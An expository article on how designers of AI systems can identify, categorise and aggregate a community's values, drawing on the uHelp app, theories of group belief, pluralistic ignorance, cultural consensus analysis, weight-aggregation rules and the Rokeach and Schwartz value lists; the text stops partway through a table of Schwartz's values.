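# Identifying and categorising the values a community holds, for the design of ethical AI systems

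## What has to be found out, and what counts as a value

Value identification means establishing which values matter to a particular person or group in a particular setting. A value is an abstract idea of what is desirable or important, such as fairness, privacy or security, that guides people's choices and judgements. Value categorisation means naming the values found, deciding which are the same, and grouping them under broader ones. Both tasks arise in designing an AI system for a community, meaning the people and software agents who interact through or around that system. The methods come mostly from social psychology, computer science research on multi-agent systems (where several agents, human or artificial, act on one another), and value-sensitive design, a tradition in which designers work out the values of the people affected as part of the design itself.

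The phone app uHelp shows why identifying a community's values takes more than listing a few admirable words. People use it to find help within their social network, for example to borrow chairs for a party or to get someone to cover a shift. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, report that fairness came up as an important value in design meetings with prospective users. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant balanced give and take. They did not want members who kept asking for help and never offered any. The researchers later discussed the app with a community that supports older people. Balanced give and take went against that community's values, because older people were supposed to be free to ask for help without volunteering in return. Its members understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the helpers.

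"Fairness" was the right word for both communities, but an app that enforced the mothers' version would have turned away the people the second community existed for. So a designer needs to list the values that matter in a community, name them in words its members recognise, and describe what each one means there.

The designer also needs to know how much weight each community gives to each condition. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) illustrates this with sample weights from −1 (opposition) to 1 (utmost importance). The community supporting older people gives 0 to the condition that requests should match offers and 0.9 to the even division of work. The group this paper calls single parents, from Barcelona's Association of Monoparental Families, then becomes interested in the other community's idea of even division, and ends up giving 0.8 to matching requests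 to offers and 0.7 to even division. Both communities now have the same names and meanings available, but they still need the app to behave differently because their weights differ.

### Two ways to divide the work

Researchers have cut this job up in two main ways, and categorisation sits in a different place in each.

In *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, Osman and d'Inverno (2023) describe a single "value identification and categorisation problem", which is to find out what the values are, how they relate to one another and how important each one is. In their 2024 paper on modelling, they split the problem into two stages and drop the word "categorisation". Identification now means establishing the relevant values for an individual or a collective, including the words people use for them. Representation means building a formal model of those values, with their relations, their relative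 importance and the checkable conditions that give them a concrete meaning. Categorisation is therefore divided between the two stages: naming values belongs to identification, and grouping narrow values under broad ones belongs to representation. Deciding whether two names stand for one value isn't clearly part of either stage, though it's hard to see how anyone could settle the list of values without doing it.

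Osman and d'Inverno describe three ways to identify and specify values. In an offline approach, stakeholders (the people who use the system or are affected by it) do both by hand. An online approach uses AI methods such as machine learning to identify the values and possibly to specify them. In a mixed approach, software generates proposals that people approve, reject or correct. Which approach is feasible depends a lot on the stakeholders. Doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona were ready to discuss value concepts, relations and weights explicitly, but Osman and d'Inverno suspect that this would be too demanding for ordinary users of an app like uHelp. They insist that under any approach, the result should represent what matters to the human stakeholders rather than to the AI.

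Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, propose a sequence of three steps instead. Identification determines which values are relevant to a context and produces a list of them. Estimation works out how each stakeholder prioritises the listed values, which gives each person a value system, usually a ranking. Aggregation combines the individual value systems into one or more for the group. The evidence is behaviour, which here includes both what people do and the justifications they give for it.

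The three-step sequence has no separate step for categorisation, which has to happen during identification because estimation starts from a finished list. Weighting, which Osman and d'Inverno put under representation, is done separately, in estimation. The sequence also has no separate step for giving a value a checkable meaning, work that the uHelp developers had to redo for the second community. The two schemes are compatible, and each covers something the other leaves implicit. For example, Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, use the three-step sequence while citing Osman and d'Inverno on representation, and treat elicitation and identification as the foundation for any modelling of values.

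(One warning about vocabulary. Alignment Forum's *Value identification* uses the same phrase for a different problem, that of pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced AI agent. That is about getting a target across to a machine, and it leaves open how anyone finds out what a given community cares about.)

### Three definitions

All of this assumes that one can readily recognise a value, but the literature gives little reason to think so. The psychologist Meg Rohan, whose review Osman and d'Inverno rely on, called definitional inconsistency "epidemic" in research on values. AI research has a similar problem with defining value alignment. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 articles and found the definitions diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

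Three definitions have been especially influential. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn called a value "a conception, explicit or implicit", of the desirable. This conception is distinctive of an individual or characteristic of a group, and it influences how they select among the available means and ends of action. The psychologist Milton Rokeach called a value "an enduring belief" that one way of acting, or one end state of existence, is personally or socially preferable to its opposite. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined a value as a belief about desirable end states or ways of acting that goes beyond specific situations, guides how people choose and evaluate, and is ranked against the person's other values.

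In all of these definitions, a value concerns what is desirable or preferable and relates to action. Only Schwartz's definition includes relative importance, which helps explain why his work suits computer scientists who want to weight values.

A designer can stay neutral on whether a value is a belief or a conception, as Osman and d'Inverno do. Schwartz himself gave more than one answer. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, the article that set out his theory, Schwartz (1994) also called values "desirable, trans-situational goals", and *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, a later working paper on how to measure them, uses that phrase as its definition. Kluckhohn's word "implicit" matters more in practice. If people can hold a value that they have never put into words, a questionnaire may miss it, and an observer may have to infer it from what they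 do.

Whether a value concerns an end state or conduct affects what a system has to check. An even workload among helpers is an end state, which can be checked from the distribution of tasks. "Never lie to a member" concerns conduct, and counting good outcomes will not show whether someone has broken it. All three definitions allow both kinds of value, so a method that looks only at outcomes will miss some.

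Definitions of value vary in how clearly they allow groups to hold values. Kluckhohn explicitly includes groups, and Schwartz's definition in terms of goals refers to "a person or other social entity". Rokeach is less clear, because "personally or socially" describes what is preferable and doesn't by itself imply that a group can hold the belief. Osman and d'Inverno nevertheless read his definition as covering groups. The broad reading is the useful one for a community's AI system, although it leaves open what it takes for a group to have a value.

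### Things that look like values

When researchers ask a community what it cares about, many of the answers will describe things other than values. These related concepts are harder to tell apart in a transcript than in a textbook.

According to the encyclopedia article *Values Theory and Research*, economists attribute value to objects and preferences to people. Suppose a uHelp volunteer always picks the dog-walking requests. If she just likes dogs, that is a preference, and the app can accommodate it without anyone calling it a value. If she thinks animals are owed care, and would think less of a neighbour who neglected his animals, it is a value. Kluckhohn's word "desirable" captures this distinction, since it covers what a person thinks is worth wanting, whether or not they want it. The app's records would look identical in both cases because the cases differ only in her reasons.

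Goals are harder to separate from values, because Schwartz defines values as a kind of goal. The psychologist Kurt Lewin argued that values are not goals, because a person does not try to "reach" fairness but lets it guide what they do. "Every older member gets a visit each week" is clearly a goal, because the group can achieve it. Equality is harder to classify, because people campaign for equal opportunity as a state of the world to bring about and also use it to judge this morning's rota. It is a value because of the second use, which would continue even if the campaign succeeded.

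An attitude is a judgement on a specific matter, and *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* suggests thinking of values as the abstract constructs that show up in such judgements. Opposite attitudes can come from the same value. Tzeng and Dignum imagine a polluting factory that one person defends because it brings jobs to the community and another opposes because the pollution harms the community. Both argue from the good of the community, so sorting them by their opinions would record a clash of values when they actually disagree about what their shared value requires. According to *Values* (2015), a reference article on the psychology of values, researchers also seldom study attitudes as a property of groups, whereas societies and other social groups do have norms and priorities based on values.

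"Do not ask for more help than you give" is a norm, a rule for conduct in one kind of situation, though the single mothers could well have offered it as a value. According to Schwartz in *Understanding values*, values transcend specific actions and situations, while norms and attitudes usually refer to particular ones. The uHelp case suggests a practical test, which is to see what still applies in a different community. In that case, the rule had to be dropped but fairness remained.

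But Schwartz's condition, applied strictly, would exclude much of what designers need. Liscio and colleagues argue that general lists of human values are too generic for practical applications, and they favour context-specific values, which are defined and apply within one context. "Balanced give and take" is an example. It is narrower than fairness and does not suit every community, but Osman and d'Inverno still treat it as a value, with the rule about requests and offers as one way to check it. Schwartz's condition is probably best read as requiring a value to cover many different acts within its setting, even if the setting is small. On that reading, "balanced give and take" qualifies and the rule about requests does not, though this is a matter of degree and two careful people could sort the same list differently.

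Traits are mostly a problem for those who infer values from behaviour. A trait is a consistent tendency to think, feel or act in some way. Schwartz illustrates how traits differ from values with someone who values wisdom highly but acts foolishly. People can also act in line with a value they don't hold highly. A uHelp member who answers every request within a minute may prize helpfulness above everything, or she may never have been able to say no and might advise her own daughter to live differently.

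### Why later steps cannot repair the list

Mistakes at this stage have a nasty property, which the arithmetic makes plain. Osman and d'Inverno score how well a community's behaviour fits its values by taking each checkable condition on the list, multiplying its importance *I* by the degree *s* to which behaviour satisfies it, and averaging over the *n* conditions:

alignment = (*I*₁*s*₁ + *I*₂*s*₂ + … + *I*ₙ*s*ₙ) / *n*

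In their example, matching requests to offers has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and the even division of work has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9, so the score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. Suppose the members also care intensely about privacy, but nobody listed it, and the app shows every member's home address to all the others. The score would still be 0.475. If privacy were listed with importance 1 and satisfaction −1 (the bottom of the scale that the uHelp conditions use), the score would be (0.5 + 0.45 − 1) / 3, slightly below zero.

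Better estimation cannot make up for a value missing from the list, because it only distributes weight among the values listed. If privacy is missing, the estimate will show a member who cares about it as caring about something else, perhaps security, and more data will only make that wrong result look more certain. Aggregation cannot supply the missing value either, because no method of combining rankings can produce an entry that none of them contains.

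The only remedy is to go back to an earlier step. Liscio and colleagues illustrate this with Amber, an imaginary participant in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules, whose estimated value system differs noticeably from that of society as a whole. A software agent working on her behalf asks her questions to find out why. If the list of values fails to capture what she cares about, the designers have to return to identification. If her values were wrongly inferred from her behaviour, the fault is in estimation. If she disputes that she differs from the others at all, aggregation needs another look. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it depends on Amber looking unusual. If the list lacks a value that nearly everyone holds, everyone's estimate is off in a similar way, so nobody stands out to prompt the agent's questions.

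Surplus entries do much less damage than missing ones, since members can give them a weight of zero. But if one value appears under two names, it can count twice in the average. A list can also be too coarse. Hospital del Mar gave its doctors the four standard values of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Discussion with Osman and d'Inverno brought out further values, including pain control and quality of life. Pain control is arguably part of beneficence, but the three doctors who ranked the original four values put beneficence last. If pain control had not been listed separately, a system using that ranking would have put it last too.

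## What it means for a community to hold a value

The three doctors who put beneficence last gave their own rankings, which don't settle whether Hospital del Mar puts it last. That claim about the hospital could mean that most of the staff rank beneficence last, that the staff believe their colleagues do, or that the staff have adopted the ranking together, so that a doctor who ignored it would owe the others an explanation.

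"We value fairness here" can mean that members themselves value fairness, that they think the others do, or that they share a commitment to it. Speakers rarely say which they mean, but a designer has to, because each claim can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence. Private answers show what members value, and their guesses about one another show what they think the others value. Evidence of a shared commitment comes from what members have openly accepted and what they feel entitled to complain about when someone violates it.

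### Counting heads or committing together

Philosophers call the simplest account of group attitudes "summative". *Modelling collective belief* (Gilbert, 1987) defines it as the view that a group believes something only if most of its members believe it. Anthony Quinton, whose version is the usual reference point, thought that talk of a group's beliefs and attitudes was "plainly metaphorical", an indirect way of talking about its members. On this view, whether the single mothers on uHelp value balanced give and take depends only on whether most of them do.

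Gilbert rejects this account, and Shokri (2025), in *Group Belief*, illustrates the objections with everyday cases. Ten friends each privately think that Banff is the best place to camp, but none of them has told the others. If asked where the group wants to go, one of them would say that they haven't decided, so a majority of matching opinions is not enough for a group belief. In another case, the same experts sit on two juries, one for modern art and one for classical art. One jury can give a painting a prize while the other rejects it, although both have the same members with the same private opinions. A majority may not even be necessary. If each camper's first choice is unacceptable to the rest, they may settle on Banff as the group's choice even though none of them thinks it is the best place.

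The jury case matters for AI systems because the same people often belong to several communities. A dozen doctors might put justice first when they sit as a budget committee and autonomy first as an ethics board. A system that stored one value profile per doctor and added the profiles up would assign both bodies the same priorities.

Gilbert's alternative is joint commitment, which she explains in *Joint Commitment* (2015) by starting with an ordinary personal decision. If Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way, she has made a mistake by her own standards, even if she chose the cafe on a whim. This is because her decision stands until she changes her mind, which she can do alone. A joint commitment binds two or more people in a similar way, but they make it together. Each openly expresses readiness to commit with the others, and everyone knows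 that everyone has done so. For example, two people jointly commit to dancing when one asks "Shall we dance?" and the other answers "Yes! Let's." Neither can then cancel the commitment alone, unless they have a special understanding that allows it.

Gilbert applied this to values in a 2005 essay. On her account, the members commit to "believe as a body that some item I has a certain value v" (quoted in De Vecchi, 2015, *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*). Believing as a body means, roughly, talking and acting together as a single believer would. Not every member has to believe it privately.

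The main argument for this account concerns rights. If Anna and Marco have agreed to wait together until Roberta arrives, and Marco starts to wander off, Anna has the standing to call him back, and to rebuke him if he goes. She would have no such standing if they had merely both felt like waiting. Gilbert argues that every agreement, whatever its content, comes with rights of this kind, and that their most plausible source is a joint commitment. The 2015 paper makes that case in detail only for everyday agreements and lists collective valuing as another good candidate, so the argument applies to values by extension.

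It fits uHelp fairly well. If the mothers all agreed in a meeting that they did not want members who only take, any of them could later say "we agreed on this" to a member who never offers help. A woman who downloads the app a year later is a harder case. She may fully share the value, but tapping "accept" on the terms is weak evidence that she has made a commitment with anyone.

Individualists object that joint commitment is an unnecessary addition to the personal beliefs and intentions theorists already have to work with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a common response, which is to treat group attitudes as mere fictions. Gilbert answers that joint commitment is needed to explain the rights involved. The account also requires only people exercising their wills in one another's presence, not a group mind.

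The stronger reply is that groups can commit themselves to things they don't believe. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey points to group lies, where members present something as the group's view because it is useful, not because any of them thinks it true. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela describes a communist party whose members all act on the belief that capitalist countries will soon perish, though no one personally believes it. If acceptance is enough for group belief, the party believes it. Lackey would call what the campers settle on an "official position". She reserves "belief" for cases where a significant share of the members who count believe the thing, on compatible grounds. On this view, a company whose staff have all signed a handbook that praises integrity would have an official position on integrity but may not hold it as a value.

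Shokri tries to combine elements of both views. In the compromise case, each camper can sincerely believe that Banff is the best place *given what this group is like*, while thinking it second-rate for their own holiday. A group belief then requires that a sufficient majority hold this qualified belief and know that they share it. This refinement is useful for values. A volunteer who puts efficiency first in her own life may honestly think that a group supporting older people should put patience first. Her view differs from both her personal priority and a guess about her fellow volunteers, and a question about "your values" could easily miss it.

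(De Vecchi objects from a different direction, that Gilbert treats a value as just one more thing people can have beliefs about. Some values, such as solidarity, seem collective by nature, and nobody can live up to them alone.)

A designer does not need to settle this dispute. Both sides agree that, in the Banff case, nobody privately prefers Banff and everybody has accepted it. They disagree about whether this means the group *holds* the view. It seems better to record private priorities and adopted positions separately, then ask which a given function of the system needs. An app that suggests tasks a volunteer will find worthwhile needs her private priorities, but an app that blocks members for breaking a community rule needs something the members have accepted, since a blocked member could otherwise fairly object that other people's private opinions never bound her.

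### When members misread one another

Throughout a community, members' own values can differ from what they think the others value. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance: most members privately have doubts about something, and most of them think the others don't.

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993), in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, documented pluralistic ignorance among students at Princeton. They asked students how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits on campus and how comfortable the average student felt. Students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of students in general, and also as less comfortable than their own friends. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed was the norm, while the women's did not. Students who mistakenly thought they were out of step also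 reported feeling more alienated from the university.

Comfort with drinking is an attitude, not a value, and some students may have wanted to look sensible. But a later experiment suggests that students' beliefs about their peers affect how much they drink. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) assigned first-year students either to a discussion of how students misjudge one another's views or to one about making responsible decisions as an individual. Four to six months later, the students who had learned about the misjudgement reported drinking less than the other group.

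Students drink in public but mostly keep their discomfort with drinking private, so each sees plenty of evidence that the others are happy with it. The same mechanism could easily apply to values. Suppose that most uHelp volunteers would gladly help people who never help back, but each thinks the rest insist on strict exchange. At a design meeting, they might all endorse strict exchange out of deference to a majority that does not exist. By Gilbert's standard, they would then have jointly committed themselves to it. The designer would find a shared belief about the group and a real commitment, even though hardly any volunteers privately supported strict exchange.

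### Keeping track of who holds what

Meg Rohan names most of these distinctions in her review. A personal value system consists of a person's own value priorities, and a social value system consists of that person's perceptions of other people's priorities. The term "social" is a bit misleading, since these perceptions belong to one person. A cultural value system consists of the values that a group "endorses or promotes". Osman and d'Inverno give each system a notation, in which *V* stands for the holder's value taxonomy, a structured description of the values and what they mean.

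| Rohan's term | Notation | On the Princeton campus |
|---|---|---|
| Personal value system | V^i: the values of person *i* | One student's own unease about drinking |
| Social value system | V^(i>j): what *i* believes *j*'s values to be, where *j* can be a person or a group | The same student's belief that others feel at ease |
| Cultural value system | V^x: the values of a group *x* as a whole | Whatever the student body endorses or promotes |

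Pluralistic ignorance is then a systematic mismatch between V^i and V^(i>x) across the members of *x*. The notation also covers what one community believes about another, or about one of its own members, because a group can appear in either position.

The cultural row is the weak one because Rohan's phrase covers both values that a whole membership endorses and values that a handful of leaders promote, which Gilbert and Lackey would both want to keep apart. Osman and d'Inverno specify that V^x describes the group as a whole and that individual members may diverge from it, but they leave open how a group arrives at it. The options they mention range from a company fixing the values of an assistive robot in advance, to an elected board of medical staff settling a hospital's values, to all the users of uHelp voting. It's hard to see why values fixed by the company should count as those of the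 people living with the robot.

### Inferring a shared culture from agreement

Anthropologists faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. When they ask people in a community how things are done there, they get conflicting answers and have no independent way to tell which are correct. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder showed in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) how to estimate both the correct answers and each informant's knowledge of them, using only the pattern of agreement among informants.

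The cultural consensus model rests on three assumptions. First, one answer key applies to every informant. Second, informants answer independently, so two of them agree more often than chance only because both know some of the answers. Third, each informant has a "competence", the probability *D* of knowing the answer, which is the same for every question. An informant who doesn't know the answer guesses among the *L* options with equal probability.

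Two informants *i* and *j* both know the answer with probability *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ, and then they certainly agree. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other answer with probability 1/*L*. The agreement to expect between them is therefore

*m*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ) / *L*

On yes-or-no questions, informants with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 should agree on 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 70% of them. Turning the formula round removes the effect of guessing:

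*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = (*L* *m*ᵢⱼ − 1) / (*L* − 1)

For 70% agreement this gives 0.4, the product of the two competences. Working out which informant knows more takes at least three informants. If the three products are 0.4, 0.48 and 0.3, the only competences that fit are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. With more than three informants, researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of common sources behind many correlations. They take a first factor much larger than the second (three times is a common rule of thumb) as evidence of a single culture. They then infer the key, giving more weight to informants with higher competence.

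Cultural consensus analysis assumes that a community shares a single answer key, which is a problem when the questions are about values. Suppose a hundred informants answer without error, eighty from one key and twenty from another, and the two keys agree on half of the yes-or-no questions. Informants with different keys will then agree half of the time, which the correction for guessing turns into zero. The analysis gives the eighty a competence of 1 and the twenty a competence of 0. Because the first factor is four times the size of the second, the data pass the usual test for one culture. A fifth of the community has a coherent outlook of its own, but its members get the same score as people who are guessing. A researcher who relies on the usual test alone will miss this group, which can be found by examining the second factor.

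High agreement also cannot show what people are agreeing about. If a researcher at Princeton had asked "Are students here comfortable with drinking?", the informants could have agreed almost perfectly and all been wrong. Even an accurate answer key would not show how important each value is, because a community may agree that it values punctuality but care very little about it.

*Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz, 2011) examined how far people share value priorities within and between countries. It used three large surveys with different questionnaires. One covered students and teachers in 67 countries, and the other two covered representative samples in 19 European countries and in 62 countries worldwide. Countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Most of the variation lay between people in the same country, and for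 most values nationality accounted for about a tenth of the variance or less. Only conformity values showed a pattern that made them good candidates for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings.

Part of the variation within countries is surely noise, since careless answers count as differences between compatriots. Even so, the result is a problem for any designer who hopes to rely on a fixed "Dutch" or "Spanish" value profile. It is weaker evidence about a community of forty people who chose to join the same mutual-aid group. They may agree with one another far more than their compatriots do, but this would need to be checked.

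### Combining the members' priorities

If members differ, a designer can try to combine their priorities into one statement about the group. Majority voting is the obvious method, and it can fail with just three members and three values:

- Ana ranks safety first, privacy second and fairness third.
- Ben ranks privacy first, fairness second and safety third.
- Carla ranks fairness first, safety second and privacy third.

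In a group of three, Ana and Carla prefer safety to privacy, Ana and Ben prefer privacy to fairness, and Ben and Carla prefer fairness to safety. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle, so the group has no top value even though each member has one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of modest conditions for every possible set of rankings.

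Numerical weights seem to offer a way out, because numbers always line up in order. (They do assume that one member's 0.9 means the same as another's, which nobody has a good way to check.) Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, offer a whole family of rules for combining them. A value system, for them, contains a person's preferences among values and that person's judgements of how far each action promotes or demotes each value. The judgements need aggregating too, because people apply one value differently: at a funeral, some cultures show respect by wearing black and others by wearing white. Their method combines the judgements first and then the preferences. For a single number, such as the weight of safety, it picks the group figure *g* that minimises

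(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *g*|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

where *x*ᵢ is member *i*'s figure, *w*ᵢ is that member's influence, and *p* sets how heavily large disagreements count. At *p* = 1 the rule minimises the total distance between the members and the group figure, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian. At *p* = 2 it gives the weighted mean. As *p* goes to infinity only the member furthest from the group figure matters, which they call egalitarian.

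Suppose three members give safety weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and each has equal influence.

| Rule | Group weight for safety | Total distance from members | Distance from the furthest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (median) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| *p* = 2 (mean) | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| *p* = ∞ (midpoint of the extremes) | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

Every row is the best answer to some question, but the rows differ on whether safety gets less than a third of the possible weight or more than half. They also differ in how much one person can change the result by exaggerating. Suppose the third member's true weight is 0.5 and she reports 0.9 to get her way. The median stays at 0.3, while the mean rises from 0.33 to 0.47 and the midpoint from 0.35 to 0.55. In a community of a thousand, her exaggeration would barely change the mean, but it could still move the midpoint by just as much, provided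 nobody else reported a higher weight. Liscio and colleagues raise this worry about egalitarian rules, under which one false report can significantly change the result. The trade-off is awkward because these rules also do the most for an isolated member with an honest grievance.

The family does not solve the problem of majority cycles either. In the 2022 version, preferences are pairwise comparisons, and the formula sets the number for each pair without keeping the pairs consistent. Given the yes-or-no preferences of Ana, Ben and Carla, *p* = 1 reproduces the cycle exactly, *p* = 2 gives the same cycle with a strength of two-thirds on every pair, and *p* = ∞ makes the group indifferent. The later *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version that uses rank positions. In that version, all three values would tie for second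 place, a ranking that none of the three members holds.

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the 2022 method on survey answers from 34 countries in the European Values Study. They used only two values, "religiosity" and "permissiveness", so no cycle could arise. Each country's weight for religiosity was the share of its respondents who called religion important in their lives, from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia, and its weight for permissiveness was one minus that share. The judgements came from a question about divorce and a question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, which was used as a proxy for views on adoption.

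With equal influence for every country, the consensus weight for religiosity was 0.504 under the utilitarian rule (*p* = 1) and 0.580 under the egalitarian rule (*p* = ∞). Lera-Leri and colleagues read both as a preference for religiosity, though a barely noticeable one at *p* = 1. Their country figures suggest an even weaker reading. Seventeen countries fall below 0.5 and seventeen above it, with a gap between Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. Any number in that gap minimises the total distance equally well, so the utilitarian rule did not really favour either side. The egalitarian result is the midpoint between the two extremes, Czechia and Georgia, and the other 32 countries could have answered anything in between without changing it.

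The influence given to each country mattered as much as the choice of *p*. When Lera-Leri and colleagues weighted countries by population, the figure at *p* = 1 fell to 0.444, which puts permissiveness ahead, and the consensus judgement of adoption changed from negative to positive among both religious and non-religious people. At *p* = ∞ the weights drop out of the formula, so the result stayed at 0.580.

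The exercise is rightly presented as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about Europe. A country's "weight" here is based on a head count, so Russia's 0.51 means that about half the respondents find religion important and half don't, not that the country as a whole finds it moderately important. The labels are also loose. Non-religious respondents in Azerbaijan count as holders of permissiveness, although their average judgement of adoption is −0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1, while religious respondents in Iceland average 0.54.

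On the summative account, none of 0.30, 0.47 or 0.55 is "the community's value" for safety, because two of the three members give safety a low weight and one gives it a very high one, and any single figure loses that. The figures also don't show what the members think of one another's priorities. Tzeng and Dignum describe the choice between such rules as fundamentally a normative and social choice problem, and not merely one of optimisation. This seems right, because the arithmetic can show how far each rule's result is from each member's own weight, but someone still has to decide whose distance counts.

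A computed figure could become the community's own through joint commitment. Gilbert allows that people can first commit themselves to a way of deciding, as when Jane tells Tom "You decide where we go" and he answers "Okay!". Members who have openly accepted the median rule, knowing how it works, have a reason to treat 0.30 as theirs even if they dislike it. Without such acceptance, by a vote or after deliberation, 0.30 is only an analyst's summary of them.

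### When several answers are better than one

Sometimes no single weight is an acceptable summary of how much a community values something. If half of a community gives safety a weight of 0.1 and the other half gives it 0.9, the mean and the midpoint are both 0.5, a weight that nobody holds, and the median is not unique because any number from 0.1 to 0.9 qualifies. Liscio and colleagues argue that when people cluster around different positions, a single consensus might not represent any individual, so several must be considered.

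*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for forming groups that share a value system. Each participant starts with their own value system and a limit on how far they are willing to move from it. Software links participants whose systems lie within both parties' limits. It then moves linked participants' systems towards one another while pulling each back towards its starting point, more strongly on the values that matter most to that person. It cuts links that no longer satisfy the limits. The people who remain connected at the end form one such group.

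One study grouped 876 people who had taken part in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The tightest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one person. Progressively looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. When there were eight groups, one ranked making the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole of the Netherlands first, and another ranked it last. A single consensus ranking would have hidden that disagreement from the council.

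Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues set the same limits on how far each of the 876 participants would move, based on the distribution of distances between participants, without asking them. The choice between 45 groups and one was therefore the researchers' own. The "agreements" were also simulated. The better fit the researchers report for smaller groups partly follows from the method, since a group of one fits its member perfectly.

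*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) makes explicit the trade-off between two scores for a set of clusters. Representativeness measures how well each person's assigned value system matches that person's preferences, and conciseness measures how different the two most similar value systems in the set are. Adding clusters usually improves the first score, but near-duplicate value systems make the second very low.

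Clusters still need to be checked against the data they came from. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also ran their method on the European Values Study, this time with 36 countries. At the middle setting, they got one group of mostly Western European countries and another of mostly Eastern European countries plus Italy and Portugal. They write that the more religious group rates both divorce and adoption higher. The country figures from 2022 suggest the opposite, with religious Georgians at −0.50 on divorce and religious Swedes at 0.56, so the labels on the two groups were probably swapped.

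Reporting several value systems is more accurate when members fall into clearly separated groups, and when the same groups reappear under different clustering settings or in a fresh sample of members. If the weights for safety run evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the boundaries between clusters are arbitrary, and a designer would do better to report the whole spread. Reporting clusters is also better when the groups mean different things by a value. Averaging the single mothers' idea of fairness with that of the volunteers who support older people would produce a rule that suits neither group.

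Not every system can act on several value systems. uHelp can run a separate set of rules for each community. Súdwest-Fryslân could perhaps vary some measures by district, but it cannot both become the country's energy provider and decline that role. The council can use the clusters to see which residents a decision would go against, but it still has to choose.

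## General lists of human values from social science

Every method for combining weights starts from a list of values. Designers rarely have to write one from scratch, because psychologists and political scientists have been compiling and testing general lists for over fifty years. Some of these lists describe what individuals find important, some cover only moral judgement, and some compare countries.

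### Rokeach's 36 values

Milton Rokeach published the first widely used list in 1973. He collected value words from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from the vocabulary of personality traits. He then cut them down to 36, keeping words that differed in meaning and correlated little with one another.

The Rokeach Value Survey lists 36 values. Eighteen are terminal values, or desirable end states: a comfortable life, an exciting life, a sense of accomplishment, a world at peace, a world of beauty, equality, family security, freedom, happiness, inner harmony, mature love, national security, pleasure, salvation, self-respect, social recognition, true friendship and wisdom. The other eighteen are instrumental values, or desirable ways of behaving: being ambitious, broad-minded, capable, cheerful, clean, courageous, forgiving, helpful, honest, imaginative, independent, intellectual,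 logical, loving, obedient, polite, responsible and self-controlled. Respondents rank the values within each set by their importance in their lives.

Rokeach had no theory of what kinds of values exist, so he couldn't say what his list might lack. Braithwaite and Law (1985) checked its coverage and found it fairly good, with the main gaps in physical well-being and individual rights. In *Multiple interpretations of the rokeach value survey*, Gibbins and Walker asked 71 people what they had in mind when they ranked each terminal value. The answers varied widely, so two people who both ranked "freedom" first may have meant different things by it.

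The division into two sets has not held up well either. Schwartz describes a study in which 166 Israeli teachers rated the importance of 16 values, each phrased as both a noun and an adjective, and the ratings for the two phrasings were virtually the same.

### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz's work grew out of Rokeach's list. In *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values*, Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky (1987) analysed how people in Israel and Germany rated Rokeach's 36 values and found that the ratings grouped by the kind of goal each value expressed. Schwartz then built a theory around those goals.

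Schwartz's theory starts from three requirements that every person and society has to meet: the needs of the body, coordination with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. People turn these requirements into goals they can talk about, which are their values. For example, hedonism and stimulation come from the needs of the body alone, tradition from those of the group alone, and benevolence and security from all three requirements. Schwartz derived ten values this way and arranged them in a circle, where each shares part of its motive with its neighbours.

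| Value | Goal | What it shares with the next value in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Reliance on one's own judgement, ease with diversity |
| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people and nature | Concern for others over selfish interests |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Behaviour that supports close relationships |
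| Conformity | Restraint of acts that might upset others or break norms | Putting social expectations before oneself |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Keeping arrangements that give life certainty |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Controlling people and resources to ward off uncertainty |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Social superiority and esteem |
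| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-centred satisfaction |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Desire for pleasant arousal |
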